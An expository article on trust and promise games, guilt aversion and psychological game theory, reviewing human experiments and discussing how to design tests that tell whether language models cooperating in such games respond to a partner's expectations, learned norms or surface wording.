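# How language models respond to expectations and promises in trust games

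## The games and the beliefs that matter in them

A trust game is an experiment in which one player decides whether to give money to a second player, who then decides how much to give back. Economists have used such games since the 1990s to study why people trust strangers and why strangers often repay them. Researchers now run the same games with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and count how often the models cooperate.

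Suppose a model sends its partner the message "I will share", and the partner trusts it and hands over the money. The model can now split the proceeds or keep everything. Keeping everything pays more, there are no further rounds, and the rules don't hold the model to its word. If the model shares anyway, it may be trying not to disappoint a partner who was counting on the money. It may be applying a rule learned in training, such as "keep promises", which it would have applied equally to a partner who expected nothing. Or the word "share" earlier in the conversation may have made "share" a likelier answer later on. The choice looks the same in each case, so to tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to know what the partner expects and what the model has read about those expectations. The standard games differ a good deal in how easy this is to establish.

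### The trust game and its relatives

The best-known version of the trust game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Both players start with $10. The first mover, the trustor, sends any part of her $10 to the second, the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then returns as much or as little as he likes. In a worked example from EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, the trustor sends all $10, which leaves her with nothing and the trustee with $40. If he then returns between $10 and $30, neither player ends up worse off than at the start.

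If both players care only about their own money, the trustee will keep everything he receives, and the trustor, foreseeing this, will send nothing. This reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. Most people don't play this way. In the experiment by Berg and colleagues, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Of the 28 trustees whose trustors sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and twelve returned more than their trustor had sent. The experiment ruled out the obvious selfish reasons for sending or returning money, because the players were anonymous, met only once, and had no contract to enforce and no way to punish each other.

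In a second treatment, new players first read a report of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. Trustors sent only slightly more than before ($5.36 on average), but the amounts returned followed the amounts sent more closely. This result is hard to interpret because a report of past play can change both what a trustee considers normal and what he thinks the trustor, who has read the same report, expects from him. Even without the report, the amount sent does not show what the trustor hopes to get back. A trustor who sends $5 may be hoping for $5, half of the $15, or nothing in particular.

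The ultimatum game involves dividing money but no act of trust. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of such experiments, reports that proposers often offer half and that people typically reject low offers, though a responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount. Several research teams found that proposers offered more than they thought necessary to avoid rejection, so fear of rejection explains only part of their generosity.

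In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Capraro and colleagues write the payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating while the other player defects. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

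In the repeated version, the same two players play multiple rounds and see each other's earlier moves. In some experiments they also exchange messages between rounds. If a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, defecting gains a player 2 points in that round but loses them 2 points in every later round. So if the chance of another round is always at least one half, even a wholly selfish player loses nothing on average by cooperating. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence that a player cares about the partner.

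### The promise game

A single round with a message gives a clearer view. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed such a game to study partnerships in which one side cannot observe how much effort the other puts in. Without its one random element, their game becomes the promise game:

| What happens | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor stays out | 5 | 5 |
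| Trustor enters, trustee cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Trustor enters, trustee defects | 0 | 14 |

The trustee may send the trustor a message before the trustor decides. The model that wrote "I will share" is the trustee at the last step of this game, choosing between 10 for each player and 14 for itself.

In the original game, a cooperating trustee rolled a die, and the trustor got $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, which is $10 on average. A trustor who got nothing could not tell whether her partner had failed to cooperate or had rolled badly. Without the die, she can infer the trustee's choice from her own payoff. Removing it simplifies the arithmetic but introduces another possible motive, because a trustee may dislike being caught breaking his word more than he dislikes breaking it. Charness and Dufwenberg raised that possibility in a footnote but did not explore it. Anyone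 who runs the promise game with a model should at least tell the model whether the partner will learn what it did.

Trustees in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment could write anything that did not identify them. In one message, the trustee tells the trustor to choose In, says he or she will roll, and calculates the trustor's odds. The experimenters classed another message, "Please choose In so we can get paid more", as empty talk because its writer commits to nothing. They counted any statement of what the trustee intends to do as a promise.

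Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't change the payoffs and bind nobody. They should have no effect here between selfish players, because the trustee still prefers 14 to 10 after making a promise, so the trustor should still stay out. In a repeated game, a message might help the players coordinate on one of several stable patterns of play, but for selfish players the one-shot game has only one solution by backward induction. Among people, however, cooperation rose when trustees could write messages.

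### Beliefs about beliefs

Two numbers describe what the players of the promise game believe about each other. The first is p, the probability that the trustor puts on the trustee cooperating. This is her first-order belief, a belief about what the other player will do. If she cares only about her own average earnings, she enters when 10p is more than 5, so when p is above one half. The second is q, the trustee's estimate of p. This is his second-order belief, a belief about what she expects of him. A trustee with q = 0.9 thinks she expects $9 on average, and one with q = 0.5 thinks she expects $5. He never sees p, so his estimate can be wrong.

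In traditional game theory, q makes no difference at the last step. The trustee chooses either 10 for each player or 14 for himself and nothing for the other player. A greedy trustee takes the 14. A trustee who prefers equality, or the largest total, chooses 10 each. Each of these trustees makes the same choice whether q is 0.5 or 0.9. So if a trustee's choice changes when only q changes, preferences over the money alone can't explain it.

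Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, showed how to model players who care about beliefs as well as outcomes. An ordinary utility function, u(z), depends only on z, the way the game ends. In a psychological game it becomes u(z, μ), where μ stands for the player's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. The same outcome, with the same dollar amounts, can then be worth more or less to a player depending on those beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, give the example of Abi, a taxi passenger who tips what she thinks the driver expects and feels guilty if she tips less. She would feel guilty about a $2 tip if she thought he expected $5, but not if she thought he expected $2. This motive is called guilt aversion. In the promise game, a guilt-averse trustee weighs the $4 he would gain by defecting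 against how far he would let the trustor down.

Guilt is only one belief-dependent motive, and others can have the opposite effect. For example, a trustee may want to repay kindness with kindness. If he promises to cooperate and the trustor believes him, she expects to profit from entering, so her decision to enter looks less generous. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that this trustee would then have a reason to break his promise.

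*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes an ultimatum game with two possible offers, either 5 each or 9 for the proposer and 1 for the responder. The responder can reject the second offer, which leaves both with nothing. Both players have a strong urge to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, and the proposer knows that the responder will reject the greedy offer. His choice can still depend on his second-order belief, which is his belief about what the responder expects, even though the payoffs stay the same. If he thinks the responder expects the fair offer, he has no unkindness to repay, so he makes that offer. If he thinks the responder expects the greedy offer, and so already plans to leave him with nothing, he may make it out of spite, knowing he will get nothing.

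Players' beliefs also change during play. Geanakoplos and his co-authors let utility depend only on the beliefs that players hold before the game starts. In 2009, Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory to beliefs that players revise as they go, using a trust game as their main example of why this matters. A trustor who cares about her own earnings enters only if p is at least one half. The trustee can work this out, so once she has entered, his q should also be at least one half, even if she has said nothing. If the payoff for staying out is raised from 5 to 7, as Charness and Dufwenberg did in some sessions, the same reasoning raises the minimum to 0.7. This inference depends on the assumption about her motives. A trustor who enters out of generosity, or because she likes a gamble, reveals much less about what she expects.

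In a psychological game, words can change what the trustee wants to do without changing the dollar payoffs, because they can change the beliefs p and q. Charness and Dufwenberg therefore call talk cheap only in the sense that it does not change how the players evaluate outcomes for given beliefs. By that definition, a promise is cheap talk for a purely guilt-averse trustee, since it affects him only by changing what the trustor expects. It is not cheap talk for a trustee who keeps his word for its own sake, because having promised makes defection worse for him at every value of q.

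### A language model as a player

The experimenter gives the model a prompt, a text containing the rules, the payoffs, any messages and the record of earlier moves. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the decision from it. In a repeated game, the program adds each round's moves to the prompt and sends the whole text again.

In the usual set-up, the model's only record of earlier events is the text it is given. An experimenter can add a promise the model never produced, and the model then reads it as its own earlier message. Nobody can do this to a human trustee, who remembers what he wrote. This allows very clean comparisons, since two records can differ in a single sentence. However, "the model promised" may then mean only that the record contains a promise attributed to the model.

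A model's answer to the same prompt can vary from run to run. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words or pieces of words, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely options. Near 0 the replies hardly vary, and at 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Running the same prompt many times therefore gives a cooperation rate. If 70 of 100 runs cooperate, the rate is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That margin covers only the random variation in one model's answers to one prompt, so 100 runs are not equivalent to 100 participants.

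Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, using models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models played the $10 game with tripled transfers at a temperature of 1. To vary the subjects, the researchers had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and told each model to play them. The model wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before it named an amount. The researchers also counted how many replies stayed within the $10 available, and most of the models passed this check easily. The personas make any average harder to interpret, because a model that sends $10 while playing a warm-hearted character may be predicting how such a character would behave.

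The wording of the prompt is a further worry, since wording affects people's choices too. Capraro and colleagues collect experiments in which the payoffs stayed fixed and only the language changed. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the experimenter called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", and on whether the options read "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or just A and B. Behavior in the trust game depended on whether the instructions called the other player a "partner" or an "opponent". Human subjects also have real money at stake, whereas a model has only the text to respond to.

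Charness and Dufwenberg's participants took home $16 on average. A model normally gets nothing, and the 14 it could get by defecting is just text in the prompt, like the promise and the partner's name. In their 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg use "payoff" for the material reward and "utility" for what a player wants, and warn that payoffs may not represent utility. With people, the experimenter can at least assume that they would rather have $14 than $10. With a model, even that needs testing, for instance by changing the 14 to 11 or 40 and seeing whether the cooperation rate changes. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear whether a model that chooses 10 over 14 is giving up anything it wants.

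## Three explanations of cooperation and what each predicts

Suppose a model prefers $14 to $10 but still chooses the outcome that gives each player $10. The explanation may be guilt aversion, scripted norm-following (a cue such as a promise triggers a learned rule) or transcript conditioning (the model reacts to words and numbers in the text, whether or not they relate to the partner's expectation). These explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes the partner's expectation, the cue, the wording or the payoffs.

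### Guilt aversion

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, gave guilt aversion a formula. It compares what the partner expected to earn before play began with what she ends up with. If she ends up with less, she is disappointed, and whatever part of that disappointment the player could have prevented counts against him. For a trustee facing one trustor, the formula is:

utility = own money − γ × (the trustor's shortfall from what he believes she expected)

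The weight γ is his guilt sensitivity. At γ = 0 he cares only about money, and at γ = 0.8 each dollar of her shortfall matters to him as much as 80 cents of his own. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this simple guilt. It counts only the disappointment he could have prevented, which matters when chance plays a part. In the original game with the die, a trustee who rolls and gets the losing number leaves the trustor with nothing, but he feels no guilt because not rolling would also have left her with nothing.

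In the promise game, let b be the trustee's belief about the probability the trustor puts on cooperation (the same quantity as q above), so that he believes she expects 10b dollars. If he cooperates, she gets at least what she expected, and his utility is 10. If he defects, she falls short by 10b, and his utility is 14 − 10γb. He therefore cooperates when

14 − 10γb < 10, which means b > 0.4/γ.

Charness and Dufwenberg used the same condition for the die version of their game. A trustee with γ = 0.8 has a threshold of 0.5. At b = 0.3, defecting is worth 14 − 2.4 = 11.6 to him, so he defects. At b = 0.9, it is worth 14 − 7.2 = 6.8, so he cooperates. A trustee with γ below 0.4 never cooperates, because his threshold is above 1.

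The threshold also depends on the gain from defecting. If the defector's payoff rises from $14 to $16, the trustee gains $6 instead of $4 by defecting, and with γ = 0.8 the threshold rises to 0.75. A trustee with b = 0.6 should then switch from cooperating to defecting, although neither the partner's expectation nor the outcome of cooperating has changed.

These exact numbers depend on guilt growing in proportion to the shortfall. *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that guilt grows with the square of the disappointment and that each extra euro matters a little less than the last. These assumptions change the threshold, but a trustee moved by guilt alone still cooperates more readily as b rises and less readily as the temptation grows.

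A trustee who follows the formula switches abruptly at his threshold, but the cooperation rate in a group rises gradually with b. Charness and Dufwenberg assume that guilt sensitivity, γ, varies from person to person and is unrelated to b. If γ were spread evenly between 0 and 2, for example, half of the trustees would cooperate at b = 0.4 and three quarters at b = 0.8. Random variation between a model's runs would blur the threshold in a similar way, so an experimenter should look for a rising cooperation rate without requiring a sudden jump.

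The rise can be hard to see in ordinary play, because a trustee who thinks the trustor is selfish will have b of at least 0.5 once she has entered. Attanasi and colleagues show that a sufficiently guilt-averse trustee then shares wherever his belief falls between 0.5 and 1. In the promise game, a trustee with γ = 1 has a threshold of 0.4, so he would cooperate after every such entry, just like someone who always cooperates. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can raise the defector's payoff until the threshold falls within that range, or have the trustor say that she is entering even though she expects little.

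A trustee who repays kindness returns less as b rises, since entering looks less generous when the trustor expects to profit from it. Attanasi and colleagues tried to measure both guilt and reciprocity with a questionnaire. They asked students in the trustee's role to imagine that they had taken all €4, leaving the trustor with nothing, and to say how much they would pay back if she had put the chance of sharing at 0 percent, 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. Repayments rise along this scale if the trustee is motivated by guilt, fall if the motive is reciprocity, and can form a U shape if both are present. The students differed, but guilt aversion was the most common of these motives. Since the two motives can offset each other, a flat average across a group doesn't show that every member ignores the trustor's expectation.

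Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe a variant, guilt from blame, in which a player cares how much his partner thinks he was willing to let her down. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2. If either does, Cleo loses all of it and sees only that the money is gone. A lone thief feels guilty for her whole loss under simple guilt, but may feel less guilty under guilt from blame because Cleo can't be sure which of them took it. In a trust game, guilt from blame can therefore make cooperation depend on whether the trustor will find out what the trustee did, while under simple guilt this makes no difference as long as b and the payoffs stay the same.

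Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt formula only ranks a player's choices, given his beliefs. They start from psychologists' accounts of guilt as an unpleasant emotion, but point out that the formula does not represent a utility the player "experiences", since he doesn't know his partner's beliefs and may not see how the game ended. A model whose choices fit the formula need not feel anything, and neither scripted norm-following nor transcript conditioning implies that it does. Likewise, a model's "belief" about its partner here means only an estimate that affects its choices.

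### Scripted norm-following

A trustee following a scripted rule cooperates in response to a cue. For "keep promises", the cue is the trustee's own earlier message. For "split evenly", it is the presence of an equal outcome, here 10 each. For unconditional generosity, it is any partner who stands to gain. Once the cue is present, the likelihood of cooperation doesn't depend on b, so the trustee is as likely to cooperate at b = 0.1 as at b = 0.9.

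Promise-keeping is the case most easily confused with guilt aversion. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) distinguishes a commitment-based explanation, in which people keep a promise for its own sake, from an expectation-based one, in which they keep it to avoid disappointing their partner. A promise normally also raises the partner's expectations, so comparing trustees who could send messages with trustees who couldn't does not separate the two explanations.

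Charness and Dufwenberg discuss a simple version of promise-keeping for its own sake, in which lying has a fixed cost k that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. After promising to cooperate, the trustee gets 14 − k from defecting, so he cooperates if k is more than 4, whatever the value of b. If the defector's payoff rises to 16, he cooperates only if k is more than 6. This trustee may therefore start defecting when the payoff rises, just as a guilt-averse one may, so a response to the payoff alone isn't evidence of guilt aversion. The evidence has to come from b, or from how the threshold in b changes with the payoff.

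Suppose the trustee promises to cooperate and the trustor answers, "I think there's only a 20 percent chance you'll cooperate, but I'm going in anyway." A guilt-averse trustee with γ = 0.8 who believes her values defecting at 14 − 1.6 = 12.4 and defects, but a trustee with a large enough k cooperates because he has given his word. Charness and Dufwenberg make a similar point about poker, where players bluff without guilt because nobody expects them to be truthful. If players had a fixed dislike of lying, they would find bluffing unpleasant too.

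The other scripted rules respond to different cues. An experimenter can change the cooperative outcome from 10 each to 8 for the trustee and 12 for the trustor. A trustee whose rule is to split evenly then has no even split to choose, while a generous one may still cooperate. Some papers use "guilt" to mean a dislike of earning more than one's partner. That motive also favors 10 each over 14 for the trustee and nothing for the trustor, but it does not vary with b, because it depends on what the two players get and not on what either expected.

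Cooperation that follows a norm is not always flat in b. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) follows a tradition in which a norm exists only where people have both an empirical expectation (that others usually behave in a certain way) and a normative one (that people should behave that way). Someone who follows such a norm may well stop when he thinks others no longer expect it of him. The term "scripted" excludes such cases. Learned behavior is not necessarily scripted either. If training taught a model not to let down people who are counting on it, and the model adjusts its choices to how much they are counting on it, its behavior counts as guilt aversion.

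The difference between empirical and normative expectations also helps separate guilt aversion from conformity. A trustor who writes, "You ought to share, but I'm fairly sure you won't," has a high normative expectation but a low empirical one. Only the empirical expectation counts in the guilt formula, so a guilt-averse trustee has little reason to share, because keeping the money would barely disappoint her. A conformist trustee, who wants to meet her standard, would share.

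### Transcript conditioning

In transcript conditioning, the model responds to surface features of the text. It might cooperate more often after reading the word "share", a high number, or several rounds of recorded cooperation. Since a stated expectation often contains both a high number and the word "share", it can raise cooperation even if the model doesn't use the information it contains about the partner.

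The same expectation can be worded in different ways. "There's a 90 percent chance you'll share" and "There's a 10 percent chance you'll keep everything" both imply b = 0.9, and so does "I'm counting on about $9 from this" if the trustee knows the payoffs. A guilt-averse trustee who understands and believes these messages should respond to all three in the same way. A trustee who responds to surface features may share more after the first message, which contains "90" and "share", than after the second, which contains "10" and "keep everything". It may also share more after a placebo message, such as a note that the file transfer is 90 percent complete, which contains the number but no information about what the partner expects.

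Wording can affect choices for reasons other than transcript conditioning. Capraro and colleagues report that people turn down ultimatum offers more often when the option reads "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it reads "reducing the proposer's payoff", apparently because the wording changes which choice seems morally right. Other wording changes can alter what a reader thinks the partner expects. A useful comparison therefore needs messages that are worded differently but support the same estimate of b.

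Language models can also respond to the same information about a community's views in opposite ways. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) gave three open-weight models a one-shot Snowdrift game, in which each player gets $3 if at least one of them does a job costing $1.50, and they split the cost if both do it. A player who expects the partner to do the job earns more by leaving it to them. The prompt stated what percentage of the wider community believed it was good to cooperate, and the researchers varied this in steps of five percentage points, with 1,000 runs at each step. As the percentage rose, cooperation tended to fall when the prompt didn't say why the community's view should matter, but tended to rise when the prompt added that the user cared about money, consistency between words and actions, and conforming to the community.

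The percentage described the community's view of what is good, not what the partner expected the model to do, so neither trend measures guilt aversion. But the reversal shows that sensitivity to stated beliefs reveals little on its own, because models can treat such a belief as a prediction to exploit or a standard to meet, depending on the rest of the prompt.

Asking players about expectations can change their behavior. Muralidharan and colleagues had groups of four model-driven players contribute up to 10 points each to a common pot over 20 rounds. In some runs, they asked each player after every round what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, and put the answers in that player's later prompts. This raised average contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 points in the four small models they tested. The players may have been taking others' expectations into account, or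 the numbers and mentions of acceptable behavior in the prompts may have raised contributions directly. The increase can't distinguish these explanations, because the answers used to measure expectations were also added to the prompts.

### The objection that everything is in the transcript

A model's only information about its partner comes from its training and the transcript. One could therefore object that guilt aversion and transcript conditioning are the same thing, or at least that no experiment could distinguish them.

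Part of this objection is correct. Suppose an experimenter runs 200 different transcripts and finds that the model cooperates whenever the stated expectation implies a b above 0.5. A critic can list the 200 transcripts with the observed cooperation rate next to each. This list is a rule over transcripts that reproduces every result without mentioning beliefs, and no further analysis of the same results can rule it out. The same is true of any other pattern of belief-dependent choices that an experimenter has already observed.

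The argument also applies to people. A human trustee in an anonymous experiment learns about his partner from instructions and messages too, and a critic could make the same kind of list for him. If such a list were enough to rule out beliefs, it would rule them out for everyone. Knowing that a choice depends on a text doesn't tell us how it depends on it, including whether beliefs play a part.

If messages affect the model's choice only by changing b, its estimate of what the partner expects, then two messages that support the same b should lead to the same cooperation rate when the payoffs are the same, however different their wording. If the payoffs change, the threshold in b should move as the guilt formula requires. Unlike the critic's list, the formula makes a prediction about the 201st transcript.

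The table gives the predictions for four imaginary trustees. The guilt-averse one has γ = 0.8 and believes what the trustor writes. The promise-keeper treats breaking his word as a loss of $10 and otherwise cares only about money. The even-splitter always chooses equal shares. The number-follower cooperates if the percentage in the trustor's message is above 50.

| Trustor's message | Trustee promised? | Defector gets | Guilt-averse | Promise-keeper | Even-splitter | Number-follower |
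|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60 percent chance you'll share" | Yes | 14 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| "60 percent chance you'll share" | Yes | 16 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| "40 percent chance you'll keep everything" | Yes | 14 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| "60 percent chance you'll share" | No | 14 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
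| "20 percent chance you'll share" | Yes | 14 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

An experiment that used only the situation in the top row could not identify the trustee. Adding the 20 percent message would still not distinguish the guilt-averse trustee from the number-follower. These two behave differently when the defector's payoff rises to 16, or when the trustor states the same expectation as a 40 percent chance of getting nothing.

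The critic can repair the number-follower's rule after each failure, for example by subtracting the percentage from 100 when the message talks about keeping the money, and then by requiring a higher percentage when the defector's payoff is larger. But a rule that keeps predicting correctly for new wordings and new payoffs has to involve inferring the partner's expectation from the text and weighing it against the temptation to defect. Such a rule describes a way of making the guilt-averse choice, so it no longer competes with guilt aversion as an explanation. A finite experiment can make the simpler surface rules increasingly unlikely, provided that the researchers fix their predictions before seeing the answers.

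New payoffs can help distinguish calculation from habit if they change the point at which defecting pays more. In the Snowdrift game, a player who wants only money should stop cooperating once the partner's chance of cooperating passes two thirds. When the prompt gave no reason to care about the community's view, Klingborg and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed at about that point, as if the models treated the stated percentage as the partner's chance of cooperating. All three models departed from this pattern at 100 percent, where defecting pays best. Raising the cost of the job from $1.50 to $2 would lower the switching point to one half, so a model that computes its best reply should switch earlier, while one with a fixed habit of defecting above 67 percent would still switch there.

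Klingborg and colleagues also multiplied the benefit and the cost by 1,000 and found no clear effect on cooperation. They had expected the larger stakes to outweigh the wish to conform. But for a player who wants only money, the switching point stays at two thirds when every payoff grows by the same factor. The threshold in the simple guilt formula also stays the same, because the temptation and the partner's possible disappointment both grow a thousandfold. A fixed cost of lying, by contrast, would be negligible next to a temptation of $4,000. Multiplying every payoff can therefore help separate guilt aversion from a fixed cost of lying, but testing the guilt threshold itself requires changing the defector's payoff alone.

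A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a model cooperates after "90 percent chance you'll share" but not after "10 percent chance you'll keep everything", it may be responding to surface features, or it may be guilt-averse and have misread the second message. To tell which, researchers need to measure the model's estimate of its partner's expectations separately. They could ask the model, but its answer might follow from its choice, as people's answers can when they assume that others think as they do (the consensus effect).

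## How experiments with people separated guilt from promise-keeping

Economists studying trust games with people had trouble telling guilt aversion from promise-keeping for its own sake, because a promise ordinarily also raises the trustor's expectations. To separate the two motives, experimenters had to change what the trustor expected without changing the promise, or change the promise without changing what the trustor expected.

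### Promises and expectations rise together

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their game with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 15 sessions of 24 to 36 people. Without messages, 20 of 45 trustees (44 percent) cooperated. When trustees could first write to their trustors, 28 of 42 (67 percent) did. In the version where staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5, the rate was 25 percent without messages and 49 percent with them. Every trustee chose before learning whether the trustor had entered, so these rates include trustees whose trustors stayed out.

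After the choices, the experimenters asked trustors to guess what percentage of trustees had cooperated. They then asked trustees to guess the average answer of the trustors who had entered, and paid $5 for a guess within five points. Messages raised the trustees' average guess from 46 to 64 percent in the $5 version and from 44 to 55 percent in the $7 version. In all five treatments, trustees who cooperated guessed higher than those who defected. The gap appeared even in the $5 version without messages (54 versus 40 percent), where nobody had made a promise. Guilt aversion predicts this gap, but a fixed aversion to lying does not.

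However, the same gap can appear without any guilt, through the consensus effect. Suppose half of the trustees always cooperate and half never do, whatever anyone expects of them. If each trustee assumes that 60 percent of the others are like him, and that trustors think much the same, cooperators will guess that trustors expect 60 percent of trustees to cooperate, and defectors will guess 40 percent. Their guesses differ even though no one's choice depended on a belief. Vanberg, following the psychologist Robyn Dawes, adds that this assumption can be reasonable, because people's inclinations tend to be similar and a trustee's own inclination is therefore some evidence about everyone else's. Charness and Dufwenberg concede that their design can't rule out this explanation.

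Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of promises from that of expectations. Looking only at the trustees who could write makes expectations seem a less likely explanation. Of the 48 who promised to cooperate, 38 did so (79 percent), against 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33 percent). Their guesses about what the trustors expected differed much less, at 63 and 55 percent. It would be surprising if an eight-point difference in beliefs caused a 46-point difference in cooperation. But the trustees chose whether to promise, and those who meant to cooperate anyway may have been more willing to do so.

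Charness and Dufwenberg used a regression to try to rule out a fixed aversion to lying. Holding the trustees' guesses constant, they found no difference in cooperation between trustees who could send a message and trustees who could only receive one. This test works only if guesses cause choices. If a promise makes a trustee cooperate and his guess then follows his choice, holding the guess constant removes part of the effect the regression is meant to detect.

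The effect of messages has held up in later experiments. One worry was that trustees kept their word because the experimenter was watching. Deck and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure and got results statistically indistinguishable from the original. Ederer and Schneider, in *Trust and Promises over Time*, ran the game with three times the payoffs and 707 students in Zurich and at Yale. Communication raised cooperation by about half, even among trustees who chose three weeks after writing their message, without a reminder of what it said.

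### Telling trustees what their partners expect

A player's choice may shape his belief about what his partner expects, so an experimenter can supply that belief before he chooses. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) asked one player what she expected and told her partner the answer before he decided. They did this in a trust game with hidden action, a trust game without it, and a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no move. Because the stated expectation came from her, he could not have produced it by projecting his own intentions onto her. In all three experiments, they found a correlation close to zero between her expectation and his generosity towards her.

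This is strong evidence against a general wish to give people whatever they expect, but weaker evidence that nobody has such a wish, because the responses of guilt-averse trustees and of those who repay kindness can cancel out in an average.

A trustee may also read a disclosed expectation, such as "She expects you to return $8", as a request for $8. One trustee might comply because he has been asked, which would look like guilt aversion, and another might resent the pressure and give less, which would hide guilt aversion. Ellingsen and colleagues collected the expectations in a way designed to keep them honest, which matters because a trustor who knows that her partner will read her answer has a reason to exaggerate. However, this doesn't control whether the trustee interprets the number as a request.

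In the fifth treatment of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, trustors wrote the messages and were free to ask for cooperation, but trustees did not cooperate more. Only 18 of 46 trustees (39 percent) cooperated, compared with 44 percent without messages. Yet trustees who received messages seem to have thought that their partners expected more cooperation. Their average guess about what trustors expected works out at about 58 percent, compared with 46 percent without messages. With groups this small, a modest effect on cooperation could have gone unnoticed.

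### Separating the promise from the expectation

Vanberg designed an experiment that removed the promise but kept the expectation. His 192 students in Jena, Germany, played eight rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, two players exchanged short messages before they knew which of them would decide how to divide the money, and 79 percent of messages contained a promise to cooperate. The decider, chosen at random after the messages, had the same options as Charness and Dufwenberg's trustee. The other player had no move and so could not choose whether to trust, but the two roles otherwise match those of trustee and trustor.

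Half of the trustees then got a new partner, who had been exchanging messages with someone else. These trustees knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, which they did in 96 percent of cases. The partners didn't know whether a switch had happened, so those who had received a promise expected the same amount whether they now faced the person who had made it or a stranger.

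Trustees cooperated in 69 percent of decisions when they kept their partner and 54 percent when they got a new one. Their second-order beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.76 and 0.71, a difference that could easily be chance. The breakdown by promises is more informative:

| | Same partner | New partner, who had a promise from someone else | New partner, who had no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
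| Trustee had promised: second-order belief | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Trustee had promised: cooperated | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Trustee had not promised: second-order belief | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Trustee had not promised: cooperated | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Among trustees who had made a promise, those switched to a new partner believed that she expected much more if someone else had made her a promise (a second-order belief of 0.76, against 0.62 if no one had), but they cooperated at almost the same rate, 54 against 52 percent. Those who kept their original partner cooperated 73 percent of the time, although their second-order belief was only 0.04 higher than that of trustees whose new partner had received a promise. Vanberg switched partners at random, so the gap can't be due to more honest trustees keeping their partners. The result rules out the theory that promises work only by raising expectations.

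Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word. They may feel guilty about breaking it, but on his account the guilt comes from violating an obligation, not from falling short of what their partner thought they would do.

But besides removing the promise, the switch also replaced a person the trustee had talked to with a stranger, and people may be nicer to someone they have talked to. Trustees who made no promise treated old and new partners about equally well, which is some evidence against this explanation. But only 75 of their decisions involved the original partner, and in an experiment where most people promised, those who didn't may have been unusual. The statistical tests also rest on just six session averages, because the players in a session kept meeting new partners from the same group.

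Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, kept the partners together but sometimes stopped the promise from arriving. In Tilburg, 108 pairs of participants played once. Each trustee could write a message by hand. The experimenter then drew half of the messages for delivery and replaced the others with blank sheets, and both players knew whether the message had been delivered. An undelivered promise can't have raised the other player's expectations. Even so, 14 of the 36 trustees whose promises were not delivered cooperated (39 percent), against 2 of the 18 whose undelivered messages contained no promise (11 percent). The two groups had the same second-order beliefs on average.

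At first this looked like direct evidence that people keep even unread promises for their own sake, but it could also arise because cooperative people make more promises. Ismayilov and Potters replied that some trustees seemed to cooperate only if their message arrived. If these trustees weren't reluctant to break an unread promise, they should always have promised, since a promise makes the trustor more likely to enter. Some of them evidently didn't, so they must have been reluctant to break even an unread promise. This argument assumes that people plan their messages rather carefully, and a later treatment produced evidence against it.

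In the version published in 2016, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters added a control treatment in which trustees could write messages but not promises. If making a promise causes people to cooperate, removing promises should lower the average cooperation rate, but it did not. They now concluded that promises don't make people trustworthy and that cooperators are just more likely to make them.

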